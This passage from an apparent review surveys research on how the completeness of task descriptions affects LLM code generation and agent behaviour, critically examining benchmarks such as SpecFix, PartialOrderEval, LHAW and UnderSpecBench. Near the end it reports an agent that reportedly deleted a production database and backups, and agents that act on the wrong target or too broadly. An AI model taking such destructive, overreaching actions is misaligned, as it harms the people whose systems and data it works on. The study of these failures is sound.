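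*AlphaQT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) again uses reference code, which two finance specialists developed with a language model's help and then audited by hand. Each of its 270 tasks is to compute an indicator, such as the 10-day average of closing prices, rather than write a whole strategy. A program must run, use no future data, reproduce the reference output and avoid loops, which ran 600 to 2,000 times slower than loop-free code in the paper's timing tests.

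Checking whether a program uses future data requires no reference program. Luo and colleagues run each program on the full price history and again on five shortened versions. The value for 1 March must be the same whether or not the data continue into April. A program that divides every price by the average of the whole period fails, because that average changes when the later prices are removed. *MintEval* prevents the same error by revealing prices one bar at a time.

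A program can avoid using future data and still be wrong. In one task, the program had to calculate the share of rising days among the last 20. Llama 3.1 70B shifted the data back by a day, with a comment that this would avoid looking ahead. It did, but the program then calculated the share for the wrong 20 days, and only the comparison with the reference could reveal the mistake.

That comparison can also miss errors. Luo and colleagues accept an output if its correlation with the reference is above 0.999 or its error is very small. Correlation ignores scale, so a program that returned the RSI as a number between 0 and 1 instead of between 0 and 100 would pass. A trading program that used this value with the rule "buy below 30" would buy every day.

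Gemini 2.5 Pro met all four requirements on 93.7% of the tasks. This figure can't be compared directly with Opus 5.5's 57.5% exact matches, because an indicator has no trades to manage and the standard for a match is looser.

The three levels in *AlphaQT-Bench* grade how difficult the calculation is and don't correspond to the three tiers. A Level 1 task asks for a moving average, while a Level 3 task asks for the slope of a line fitted to the last 20 closing prices, with every value stated. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 96.2% at Level 2 to 64.1% at Level 3, which shows that a model can struggle with harder problems even when nothing is missing from the description. About 40% of that fall comes from the ban on loops, since without the ban its accuracy fell from 98.1% to 79.0%. Difficulty isn't fully separated from missing detail, though, because Luo and colleagues describe the logic at Level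 3 as "often underspecified".

### Gaps that nobody intended

All of these checks assume that the description contains everything the program needs. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, give a useful way to see what happens when it doesn't. They distinguish the behaviour that a benchmark's tests check, the behaviour that the description requires and the behaviour of the reference program. In a well-made task each is contained in the next:

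$$B(\text{tests}) \subseteq B(\text{description}) \subseteq B(\text{reference})$$

If the tests check less than the description requires, a wrong program can pass. Yao and colleagues examined 4,487 passing solutions by leading models on five benchmarks of software work and found that 34.4% violated a requirement of the task. Tests can also fail a program that meets every requirement, because a reference program has to make choices that the description leaves open, and a test may check for identical behaviour.

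In one example from Yao and colleagues, an option for writing output to a file joins a format and a file name with a colon, as in "csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv". The prompt does not make clear how to handle a file name that itself contains a colon. The reference program supports such names, but many of the models' programs do not. The researchers count this as a defect in the prompt. To avoid penalizing models for such cases, they derive their tests from the description and use the reference program only to confirm each test's expected result.

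The older programming benchmarks have many gaps of this kind. *One-to-many testing for code generation from (just) natural language* (Uniyal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reviews problems from MBPP. One problem is to write a function that finds "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The tests require the text "Found a match!" or "Not matched!", which no programmer could guess from the description. Testers usually avoid this by putting the tests in the prompt, which makes them part of the specification.

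Uniyal and colleagues gave models only the descriptions and accepted several forms of answer, such as true or false, or a list of the matching sequences. Accepting these forms raised the share of problems that GPT-4 Turbo solved at least once in 25 attempts from 66% to 90%, and also rewording the descriptions raised it to 96%. Most of the apparent failures were therefore due to the form of the answer. The new scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers added acceptable forms after looking at programs that had failed.

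Other ambiguities affect the calculation itself. An MBPP problem asks for the surface area of a square pyramid with a given base edge and "height", and gives one example, in which an edge of 3 and a height of 4 should produce 33. If the height is the slant height, measured up the middle of a face, the area is 3² + 2 × 3 × 4 = 33. If it is the vertical height, the more natural reading, the area is about 34.6. All 20 programs that DeepSeek-V3 wrote used the vertical height and failed the example in the prompt. The specification was complete in a strict sense, since the example settles the question, but the word "height" suggests the wrong formula.

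The pyramid example comes from *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation*, by Jia, Morris and colleagues, which introduces SpecFix, a tool that finds and rewords ambiguous problem descriptions. SpecFix has a model write 20 programs and groups them by behaviour. If the programs disagree, or fail the examples in the description, SpecFix selects or repairs a program that fits the examples and asks the model for a small rewording that would lead to that program. It changed "height" to "slant height" in the pyramid problem, and DeepSeek-V3 then solved the problem every time.

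On average, SpecFix modified 43.58% of the descriptions in HumanEval+, MBPP+ (a version of MBPP with more tests) and LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems. This figure probably overstates the share of descriptions that are ambiguous. The average was 77% for LiveCodeBench, against 29% for HumanEval+ and 25% for MBPP+, yet LiveCodeBench has the fullest descriptions of the three. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026), a study of deliberately removing details, notes that LiveCodeBench problems include limits on the inputs, output formats and several worked examples. The problems are also hard, and the four models in the SpecFix experiment solved only 29% to 38% of them. Programs with different bugs give different outputs even when the description is clear, and SpecFix can't distinguish these differences from those caused by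 ambiguity.

The figure also depends on the model and the choice of benchmarks. SpecFix changed 20% of the HumanEval+ descriptions with DeepSeek-V3 and 40% of the same descriptions with GPT-4o. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (2025), left out LiveCodeBench and one of the models, and reported a figure of 23.93%.

The effect on scores is a better measure of how much the wording matters. Rewording the descriptions raised pass@1 by 4.09 percentage points across the three benchmarks. Descriptions reworded for one model usually helped the others too, which suggests that many of the difficulties came from the text. One exception was GPT-4o-mini's rewordings of MBPP+, which improved its own results on the modified problems but lowered those of all three other models. Some of these rewordings may have suited that model more than they clarified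 the task.

SpecFix can also miss real ambiguities. If all 20 programs make the same wrong assumption and the examples don't expose it, the tool finds nothing to repair. Richter and Papadakis found that, given the original descriptions, models consistently produced the same wrong behaviour in over 10% of MBPP tasks, 3% of HumanEval tasks and 32% of LiveCodeBench tasks. These figures have a similar weakness to SpecFix's, because a model can repeat the same mistake on a clear problem.

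Trading descriptions allow the same accidents. In *AlphaQT-Bench*, some programs for RSI-type indicators diverged from the reference because they started the running average differently. "14-day RSI" alone doesn't specify how to start it. Luo and colleagues attribute the divergence to poor reasoning by the models, but they concede that their scoring may miss valid alternatives where a financial definition is ambiguous.

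*BacktestBench* (2026) checks for this problem with an audit prompt that instructs the reviewing model to record an error if a strategy mentions a "moving average" without the number of days, or a "price" without specifying which one. A reviewer can only catch the omissions it looks for, though, and may assume a familiar convention without noticing that the text never stated it. A more direct check of Opus 5.5's 55 silent failures would be to find the first bar where each program departs from the reference and see whether the message or the conventions specify what should happen there.

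## Changing the amount of detail while keeping the task fixed

The three levels of AlphaForgeBench use different queries, so a difference in score between levels may come from the amount of detail or from the tasks themselves. A within-task comparison rules out the tasks as a cause. Testers take one problem and one set of hidden tests, write several descriptions of the problem that differ in detail, and have the same model write a program from each.

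Murr, Grainger and Gao (2023), in *Testing LLMs on Code Generation with Varying Levels of Prompt Specificity*, made an early comparison of this kind with 26 simple Python problems. One was to sort the even numbers in a list and leave the odd ones where they were. Five models received each problem in four forms, and their programs passed the following numbers of tests, out of 315:

- description only: 222
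- description with example tests: 228
- example tests only: 231
- example tests only, with the function's name hidden: 200

The first three scores are too close to rank because each has a standard error of at least eight tests. Hiding the name made a clearer difference. A name like "sort_even_numbers" describes the task, so it is part of the specification.

### From a bare function name to full instructions

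Zi, Menon and Guha (2025), in *More Than a Score*, built a much finer scale, PartialOrderEval. They wanted to know why models that do well on HumanEval do worse on ParEval, a set of scientific-computing problems in C++. The models might lack specialised knowledge, or the descriptions might leave out too much. The study used all 164 HumanEval problems and 60 ParEval problems in two versions, one for ordinary code and one for parallel code, which splits a calculation between several processor cores.

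For each problem, GPT-4.1 read the original description and the reference solution, then wrote a step-by-step account of how the function works without copying the code. This became the most detailed prompt. The least detailed prompt has no description at all, only the function's name, its inputs and any code it relies on. The researchers made 39 more prompts by thinning the fullest one in three ways:

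- A small language model summarised it in at most 10, 25, 50, 75, 100, 150 or 200 words (7 prompts).
- A program kept a random 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the paragraphs, with four different selections at each level (16 prompts).
- A program deleted one continuous block containing 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the sentences, from four different places at each level (16 prompts).

That makes 41 prompts per problem. Zi and colleagues then asked whether more detail ever makes a model do worse. If D is a measure of detail and M(p) is the program that model M writes from prompt p, the condition for "never" is

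$$p_1 <_D p_2 \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[\text{eval}(M(p_1))] \le \mathbb{E}[\text{eval}(M(p_2))]$$

where eval is 1 if the program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise, so that each side is a pass@1. This is the monotonicity condition. The order is only partial because some prompts have no common measure, for instance a 50-word summary and a random 40% of the paragraphs.

An ideal reader would satisfy the condition whenever p₂ contains everything in p₁ and more. The extra requirements shrink the set of programs that fit the description but leave the correct ones in it, so a reader who picked at random from that set would be more likely to pick a correct program. But D counts words, paragraphs or sentences, and a longer prompt does not always contain everything in a shorter one. For example, two prompts made from random selections of paragraphs may have nothing in common.

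Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open model from 2024, had these pass@1 scores:

| Prompt | HumanEval | ParEval, parallel code |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 0.280 | 0.483 |
| 80% of the paragraphs | 0.747 | 0.767 |
| 200-word summary | 0.921 | 0.800 |
| Full detail | 0.860 | 0.967 |
| The benchmark's original prompt | 0.866 | 0.667 |

On HumanEval, the score rises quickly, to 0.799 with 50 words and 0.860 with 100. On the parallel problems, it rises slowly and is still well below the full-detail score even with 200 words. Zi and colleagues conclude that the condition generally holds if the measure of detail is reasonable.

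The clearest exception is the fall on HumanEval from 0.921 at 200 words to 0.860 at full detail. The paper suggests that very long prompts may be redundant or overload the model. At full detail, the model solved ten fewer of the 164 problems, with one program per problem. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if the model failed twelve problems it had solved at 200 words and solved two it had failed, but a plausible one if those numbers were 25 and 15.

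The amount of text is also a poor measure of the information in it. On HumanEval, keeping 80% of the paragraphs gave a lower score than a 50-word summary did. A summary usually keeps the main point, whereas a random deletion can remove the one sentence that states it. With no description, the parallel problems have the higher score, probably because many of their functions have informative names, such as "prefixSum", the standard term for a running total.

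### Missing knowledge or missing instructions

Part of the rise from 0.667 to 0.967 on the parallel problems comes from how the researchers made the prompts, so the rise is weaker evidence than it looks that the model could already write these programs and only lacked instructions. The researchers required the fullest prompts to reach a pass@1 of at least 0.8 with Qwen2.5-Coder-14B itself, and edited or regenerated those that did not. This affected 19 of the 60 parallel problems. If the model failed all 19 with the first drafts, those drafts would have scored at most 41 out of 60, or 0.683, barely above the original prompts' 0.667.

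The other models give a fairer test, since nobody adjusted the prompts to suit them. The smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 0.300 on the original parallel problems and 0.429 with 80% of the detailed paragraphs. So added detail helps, though the gain is smaller than in the headline figures.

The detailed prompts were written from solutions, so they supply missing knowledge as well as missing instructions, and a higher score doesn't show which of the two the model needed. The original prompt for the prefix-sum problem already gives the task in full, with an example in which the list 1, 7, 4, 6, 6, 2 becomes 1, 8, 12, 18, 24, 26, so it belongs in the explicit tier. The 25-word summary for the parallel version adds a method: split the list into chunks, sum each one, then adjust the chunks to account for those before them. A programmer who knew parallel computing would not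 need to be told this.

The comparison does show that the model can turn a detailed method into code. When it fails with the original prompt but succeeds with the detailed one, it probably had trouble finding the method. This applies to 2024 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and stronger models would presumably need less help.

Zi and colleagues also found that longer summaries more often described inputs and outputs, unusual cases and individual steps. Because these details became more common together, their separate effects are unknown.

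In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) varied the kind of detail more directly, in an experiment with 72 people who had studied how to write software requirements. Each person used ChatGPT-4o to write a Python program that either suggested meeting times or checked whether resources could meet a set of requests. Everyone with the same task received the same short description. One group could start at once. A second first had to fill in a template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. A third had to fill in a longer template that also covered forbidden behaviour, edge cases, tie-breaking rules and properties that must always hold.

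Compared with the first group, the second had 8.7% fewer failures on the hidden tests and the third had 47.2% fewer. The longer template apparently led people to settle details they would otherwise have left to the model. It also pointed them towards what the tests checked, because Onagh and Nayebi sorted the tests into much the same categories, such as edge cases and tie-breaking. The size of the effect may therefore be specific to these two tasks and tests.

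### When less detail helps

Models sometimes write better programs from less precise prompts. Akli and colleagues made three altered versions of each problem description in HumanEval and in a set of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. The first replaced precise words and names with vaguer ones, the second removed a single constraint, and the third added typing and formatting errors. Ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote one program for each version at temperature 0, and the tests stayed the same.

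Removing a constraint lowered pass@1 by an average of 11.8 percentage points on HumanEval but only 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench. Vaguer wording lowered it by 7.1 points on HumanEval and 0.2 on LiveCodeBench. Much of the HumanEval loss came from changing names. For Claude Sonnet 4, rewording the description while keeping the function's name made almost no difference, but changing the names as well lowered the score by 7.3 points. The model may have inferred the task from the original name, or the name may have helped it recall a solution from its training data, since HumanEval is old and widely copied.

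LiveCodeBench descriptions are more robust because they repeat much of their information. One problem asks for the smallest possible sum of n "distinct positive" integers, no two of which add up to k. Without those two words, the sum has no lower limit, because integers can be negative. But the prompt still contains an example in which n = 5 and k = 4 give 18, which is 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 6. A careful reader can infer the missing words from this example, so deleting them removes less information from the whole specification than from the sentence.

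The average effect on LiveCodeBench is small, but many individual results changed. When a constraint was removed, the average model failed 39 problems that it had solved before and solved 29 that it had failed. Akli and colleagues argue that many of the improvements occurred because a word or number in the original prompt had triggered a familiar solution that did not fit.

Akli and colleagues' main example is a problem about roads that connect cities without forming any loops. The program must find the length of the shortest journey that visits every city, which is twice the total length of the roads minus the length of the longest path between two cities. With the original prompt, the model subtracted the longest single road instead and got 14 rather than 11. When the prompt no longer gave the maximum length of a road, the model used the right formula. Akli and colleagues think that this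 limit, together with a warning about very large numbers, had led the model to the wrong formula. In another problem, a model processed a chain of exchanges backwards when the prompt said "currency", but correctly processed it forwards when the word was changed to "resource".

These explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the results were known, and chance could produce much of the same pattern. If a model is close to solving a problem, almost any change of wording may determine whether it succeeds. Running the model at temperature 0 makes each result repeatable but doesn't remove this sensitivity. The paper's totals imply that typing and formatting errors, which remove no information, turned 296 failures into successes on LiveCodeBench, about as many as the 294 from removing a constraint.

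Akli and colleagues put most weight on 47 cases in which at least two models improved and none got worse. But with ten models and more than a thousand problems, a rough calculation gives about 65 such cases if each model's improvements and losses fell on problems at random. The 47 cases are therefore no evidence of a common cause. Running both versions of those prompts many times would show whether the improvements are real. Akli and colleagues themselves call for controlled experiments to confirm the causes.

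The average effects are more reliable. They show that removing a detail from a description matters a great deal if the detail appears nowhere else, and very little if an example or a format rule repeats it.

### Visible tests as part of the specification

Tests can supply requirements that a description leaves out. In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) measured how much this helps on 148 difficult tasks from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python problems that use many software libraries. BigCodeBench has a detailed and a concise description of each task, and they used the concise one. Five models wrote programs from the description alone, with all the tests visible, or with about half of them visible. In two further conditions, the models saw the same tests but were told not to use them.

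| Model | No tests | Half the tests | All the tests | All the tests, "do not use" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 24.3% | 41.2% | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| Phi-4 | 23.6% | 42.6% | 54.7% | 56.8% |
| OpenCoder 8B | 17.6% | 29.7% | 37.8% | 38.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 15.5% | 29.1% | 37.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 24.4% | 39.5% | 49.2% | 52.4% |

The scores are pass@1, and a program had to pass all the tests, whether or not the model had seen them. Showing the models the tests roughly doubled their scores, and telling them to ignore the tests made little difference.

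Ben Sghaier and colleagues treat this mainly as a failure to follow instructions, but it is at least as interesting as a measure of how much the concise descriptions omit. Once a model has read in a test which type of error a function should raise, it is hard to see how it could write code as if it had not. The instruction did considerably change the programs some models wrote, though their scores stayed about the same.

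Seeing some of the tests also helped the models pass tests they did not see, as a specification should, so the gains probably did not come mainly from writing code to fit the visible tests. The 148 tasks have 854 individual tests. With all of them visible, each model passed between 213 and 230 that it had failed before. With about half visible, the number was still between 175 and 193. If the models had merely fitted the visible tests, the gain should have been about half as large.

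The gains are much larger than in the 2023 comparison, where adding tests to the description raised the total only from 222 to 228. Those problems were simple and their descriptions nearly complete, so the tests added little information. The same model could appear to need tests in one benchmark but not in another because of how the testers wrote the descriptions.

### Formal specifications

A formal specification states in logic what a program must do, so that a computer can check a proof that the program does it. Its preconditions define which inputs are allowed, and its postconditions define how the output must relate to the input. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) prepared formal specifications for 1,006 programming-competition problems, along with correct Rust code and proofs that the code meets the specifications. They could then vary both the form and the amount of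 the material by giving a model the ordinary description, the formal specification or both. In a separate task, the model had to write the formal specification from the description.

| Model | Code from description | Code from formal specification | Code from both | Formal specification from description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.51% | 77.44% | 84.49% | 57.16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.43% | 77.24% | 80.62% | 27.24% |
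| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.14% | 80.62% | 89.86% | 22.56% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 82.50% | 43.94% | 51.59% | 0.40% |

All ten models in the test did worse with both documents than with the description alone. This breaks the monotonicity condition far more clearly than the dip on HumanEval did, because the longer prompt contains all of the shorter one plus a correct specification. Xie and colleagues found that many of the failures occurred because models copied number types that exist only in the specification language into the Rust code. The program then did not compile, even if its method was right.

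Xie and colleagues point out that the models have also been trained on far more programming problems in English than in formal logic. Many of these problems come from LeetCode, a popular practice site, so an English description may lead a model to reproduce a published solution. Both effects would favour the English description regardless of how completely it defines the task.

The gap between writing code and writing specifications also needs careful interpretation. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for nearly every problem but a correct specification for little more than half, working from the same descriptions. To pass, a precondition had to allow exactly the right inputs, and a postcondition had to accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. A model can evidently act on a requirement without being able to state it in this notation. The notation must have been the main obstacle for Qwen 3.6,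 which produced only four correct specifications. It is less clear how much of GPT-5.5's gap the notation explains.

People also find it hard to state requirements completely. After expert review, automatic tests still found 60 incomplete postconditions in the benchmark. One was for a problem that asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. The original postcondition accepted −9 and −8 as positions. Xie and colleagues corrected it before testing the models.

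A formal specification can help a lot when the description is vague. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, wrote formal specifications for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems users reported in open-source Python projects. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85.0% of them without a specification and 95.1% with a correct one. When it had to write its own specification and check its work against that, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit.

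SWE-Proof and VeriContest start from different task descriptions, which may explain why their results look opposite. A competition problem already gives complete instructions in English, so a formal version adds little except an unfamiliar notation. A bug report often leaves open what the repaired program should do. The specifications in SWE-Proof fill in such gaps, partly because the system that wrote them had access to the correct repair and the hidden tests. Ma and colleagues checked that the specifications did not give away the repair's code, but the specifications still contain decisions that the bug report may not, like the detailed prompts in PartialOrderEval.

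A specification that the model writes for itself adds no new information, which may be why it did not help. Onagh and Nayebi's templates added none either, but they prompted a person to supply some.

### Agents that can look for the missing detail

The newer models mostly work as agents, which can read files, run programs and try again, so what they know when they write code depends less on the prompt. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) gave Kimi K3, an open model from 2026, twelve descriptions of each of five tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The fullest structured description had eight sections, including requirements, edge cases and worked scenarios. The shortest kept only a heading and a few sentences about what the user wanted. Smékal ran each description fifteen times at each of three settings for how long the model should think, for a total of 2,700 runs.

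Cutting the full description to the shortest one lowered the share of successful runs by an estimated 1.9 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a fall of 7.4 to a rise of 3.6. It raised the cost by 29.7%, mainly because the agent took more steps. So the agent usually found out what the description had left out, but doing so cost more. The extra cost ranged from 13% on one task to 115% on another, so five tasks are too few for a reliable average. The tasks were also too easy to show much about the effect on success, since the agent solved four of them at least 98% of the time.

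The form of the detail again mattered more than its length. Removing the worked scenarios, which give an initial state, an action and the expected result, made the agent take 7% more steps. Removing the list of success criteria, which describes the same behaviour in general terms, had no measurable effect. The raw output of the failing tests, without any explanation, was one of the prompts that required the least work from the agent. When the model was limited to little reasoning, this prompt required the least work of any realistic prompt on four of the five tasks.

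Smékal found that detail matters less when the model thinks for longer. Without the scenarios, the agent took 20.1% more steps at the lowest thinking setting but only 2.1% more at the highest. A test that reports only success rates could therefore show no difference between a full description and a less detailed one, even when the model takes more steps with the less detailed one.

However, an agent can recover missing details only if its surroundings contain them. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 48 tasks and found that they succeeded less often when the instructions left out goals, context or constraints.

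## Missing parameters: inferring, guessing and asking

With full instructions, the agents that Huang and colleagues tested succeeded in 76.5% of runs. Success fell to 19.4% when the instructions left out context, such as which data source to use, to 12.5% when they left out the goal, and to zero when they left out the constraints. Without the constraints, the agents still finished the work in 77.5% of runs, but every finished run broke a rule that the researchers had removed, such as a ban on accessing certain material in a scheduling task.

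Whether a model should infer a missing detail, choose one or ask for it depends on the kind of detail. An agent can often find the right data file by searching the available files, but it can't work out a ban that nobody mentioned. A parameter-inference tier can mix several kinds of missing detail.

### Four kinds of missing value

Sometimes a missing detail can be inferred from the rest of the specification. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a problem about a stack of 100 cards, each labelled 0. The program receives at most 100 instructions, each of which either adds a card or removes the top card and prints its number. The shortened description omits the guarantee that the stack always has a card to remove, but this still follows from the other details, because 100 instructions can remove at most 100 cards. The correct response is to infer this and write the program.

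In other cases the field has a convention. "Return the median of a list" does not specify how to handle an even number of values, but the standard answer is the mean of the middle two. A trader who writes "RSI" without a number of days most likely means 14. The model should use the convention and mention it, perhaps in a comment, so that a user who wanted something else will notice.

Some choices have several defensible answers. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, gives the example of a function that computes the volume of a sphere from its radius. If the radius is −2, the program could report an error or apply the formula anyway and return −33.51. Either is correct, though again the user should be able to see which one the program does.

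Finally, a task may depend on a value that only the requester knows, such as the limit in "Flag every expense above our approval limit." The model should ask for the limit or, if it can't ask, make it a required input. A test shouldn't give full marks to a program with a built-in limit of $500, even if that figure happens to be right, because the model could only have guessed it.

The boundaries between these kinds depend on what the model can see and who is asking. An agent that can open the company's expense policy can look up the approval limit. "Oversold" conventionally refers to an RSI level of 30, but alternatives such as 20 are defensible, and a trader may have in mind a number that only they know. AlphaForgeBench's Level 2 scores all such missing parameters by investment return, so its results can't show which kinds a model handles well.

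A model can also guess and tell the user what it assumed. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, sorts responses into three groups: the agent asks a question, states an assumption and goes ahead, or shows no sign of noticing the gap. Stating an assumption is often the best way to handle a convention or an open choice, since it takes little of the user's time and lets them see the decision.

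### Testing which details agents can guess

Instead of deciding in advance which details a model can infer, testers can remove a detail and see what happens. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, a project at the data company Scale AI, turned this into an automatic procedure for long agent tasks. A language model first divides a complete task description into pieces of information and assigns each to one of four kinds:

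- Goal: what to produce. "Write the summary" leaves open its subject, readers and length.
- Constraint: the rules or thresholds to apply. "List top customers" could refer to revenue or to the number of orders.
- Input: which data, file or tool to use, as in "use the latest dataset".
- Context: background knowledge, such as who "the team" is in "send the report to the team".

These kinds describe the role of the missing information, not whether anyone could infer it. For that, the language model gives each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality estimates whether the task would fail without the piece, and guessability estimates whether an agent could infer it. They combine as

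$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability})$$

A file name that is essential (1) and impossible to guess (0) has a priority of 1. If the folder contains only one file, guessability might be 1, which would lower the priority to 0 even though the name is still essential.

The procedure can then delete a piece, replace it with vague words such as "the file", or replace it with a generic phrase such as "an appropriate format". Pu and colleagues found that vague wording can be particularly hard for agents to handle. It often led them to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas they sometimes noticed the gap left by a deletion. All 285 task variants in the published benchmark were made by deleting one or two pieces.

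The two scores are only a language model's predictions, so Pu and colleagues check them by having agents attempt each variant several times. Let c be the number of successes and S the set of different end states, where an end state records which of the task's checkpoints the agent passed. The variants fall into four classes:

- Outcome-critical: c = 0, so the agents always fail.
- Divergent: c > 0 and |S| > 1, so the outcome varies.
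- Benign: c > 0 and |S| = 1, so the agents succeed every time.
- New task: c = 0 and |S| = 1, and a language model judges that the agents correctly completed a different task.

The method has a flaw, because deleting a detail can leave a request that still seems complete. The last class, new tasks, separates out these cases. If "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", agents will fail the original checks, but nothing in the new request suggests that anything is missing. Of 233 candidates made from TheAgentCompany, a set of simulated office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks.

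These classes depend on the agents in the trials as much as on the missing information. A stronger model might infer a file name that none of the trial agents did, and the variant would then no longer be outcome-critical. The classes also depend on the number of trials. An agent that succeeds one time in five has a 51% chance (0.8³) of failing three times in a row, so with three trials a hard but solvable variant could easily end up in the "always fail" class.

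Five models had the following success rates on MCP-Atlas, a set of tasks that require agents to use various software tools. A task counts as a success if at least one of three runs passed. The "can ask" columns give the rates when the agent could question a simulated user.

| Model | Full description | One piece removed | One removed, can ask | Two pieces removed | Two removed, can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
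| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60.5% | 73.7% | 38.7% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 50.0% | 71.1% | 43.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 44.7% | 68.4% | 40.3% | 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 44.7% | 76.3% | 35.5% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 52.6% | 63.2% | 38.7% | 66.1% |

Three models scored 100% because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that these models could solve. They also chose the mix of variants: 50 outcome-critical, 30 divergent and 20 benign. Agents that behaved as they had in the trials would therefore solve about half of the variants without asking, and the five models' overall scores of 39% to 47% are close to that. So the table doesn't show how much a typical omission lowers scores. The gains from asking are more informative, since each compares the same variants with and without a user to consult.

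Opus 4.5 gained 41.9 points from asking when two pieces were missing, but only 13.2 when one was. Its final score was also slightly higher with two pieces missing, at 80.6% against 73.7%. Pu and colleagues suggest that the user had more information to give. But the two groups contain different tasks, and the percentages imply that only 38 of the 100 variants had one piece removed, so the difference in final scores could easily be chance.

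The models differed widely in how often they asked. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its runs, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, Gemini 3 Pro in 63% and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, GPT-5.2 still asked in 81% of runs, but Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and Gemini 3 Flash never did. GPT-5.2's questions raised its success on the repairs from 69% to 91%, but on MCP-Atlas it gained about half as much per question as the other models.

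How often a model asks also depends on how available its instructions say the user is. Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs when its instructions said that the user was waiting to help, but 124 when they described a busy executive. Access to the simulated user raised the average share of checkpoints it passed by 25.6 points in the first situation and 16.7 in the second. A model may therefore ask few questions because the situation gives it good reason not to, rather than because it failed to notice the missing information.

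### Acting on unclear instructions

A wrong guess matters more when an agent can delete things. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 incident in which an agent working on a test system reportedly deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which provides software to car-rental businesses. The paper's benchmark, UnderSpecBench, measures how unclear instructions contribute to such mistakes across 69 families of routine operations tasks, such as removing old code branches or restarting a service.

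Each family has one correct action and a fixed environment, which allows comparison within a task. The instruction varies in three ways. There are four levels of clarity about the intended action and four levels of certainty about the target, from a full name to phrases like "the old one" that fit several objects. The operation is also set on either a contained system or a shared one, where a mistake would affect other people. This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in all.

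A program compares the system before and after each run. A run is a safe success if the agent did the intended thing and nothing else. It can also hit the wrong target, act too broadly, or both. Ji and colleagues tested three models in different harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools, with these results as a share of all runs:

| Harness and model | Safe success | Wrong target | Too broad | Asked |
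|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 38.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 20.3% | 31.0% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 24.3% | 31.4% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 36.8% | 31.8% | 44.4% | 1.7% |

Between 27.0% and 46.3% of all runs hit a wrong target or acted too broadly. The paper's headline figure of 55.8% to 67.8% covers only the runs in which the agent did something, which the abstract doesn't mention. The models also compare differently depending on which runs are counted. DeepSeek V4 has by far the most safe successes, but it also acted in 83% of its runs. When it acted, it was right about 44% of the time, the same as Haiku in Claude Code, which acted about half as often.

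Uncertainty about the target reduced safe successes the most. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that succeeded safely fell from 67.9% with a fully named target to 8.6% with the vaguest one. Vagueness about the intended action lowered it from 50.9% to 29.4%. Agents also asked more often as the target became less certain, perhaps because "which of these three branches?" is easy to ask. But they acted about as often when the operation was on a shared system (64.0% of runs) as when it wasn't (65.5%).

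Missing information doesn't explain every error. Even when the instruction named the target in full, the action was too broad in 31.4% of the runs that included one. The scoring also accepts only one safe action per task, so it may penalise a defensible alternative, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge. Two of the three models are small, and stronger models may be more careful. The effect of the harness is probably more general, since Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode. Huang and colleagues also found that asking rates varied more between harnesses than between models.

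### Why the same answer every time can still be wrong

SpecFix treats disagreement between the programs a model writes from the same description as a sign that the description is ambiguous. Several tools that generate questions for the user do the same.

Richter and Papadakis tested this assumption with descriptions that other researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Each of three models wrote ten programs per description. Disagreement increased on average, but on the altered MBPP tasks all ten programs behaved identically in 50% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the type of flaw. Richter and Papadakis call this semantic collapse, and they class it as detrimental when the shared behaviour is not the intended one. Detrimental collapse affected 23% to 55% of the altered MBPP tasks, compared with 10% to 11% of the originals.

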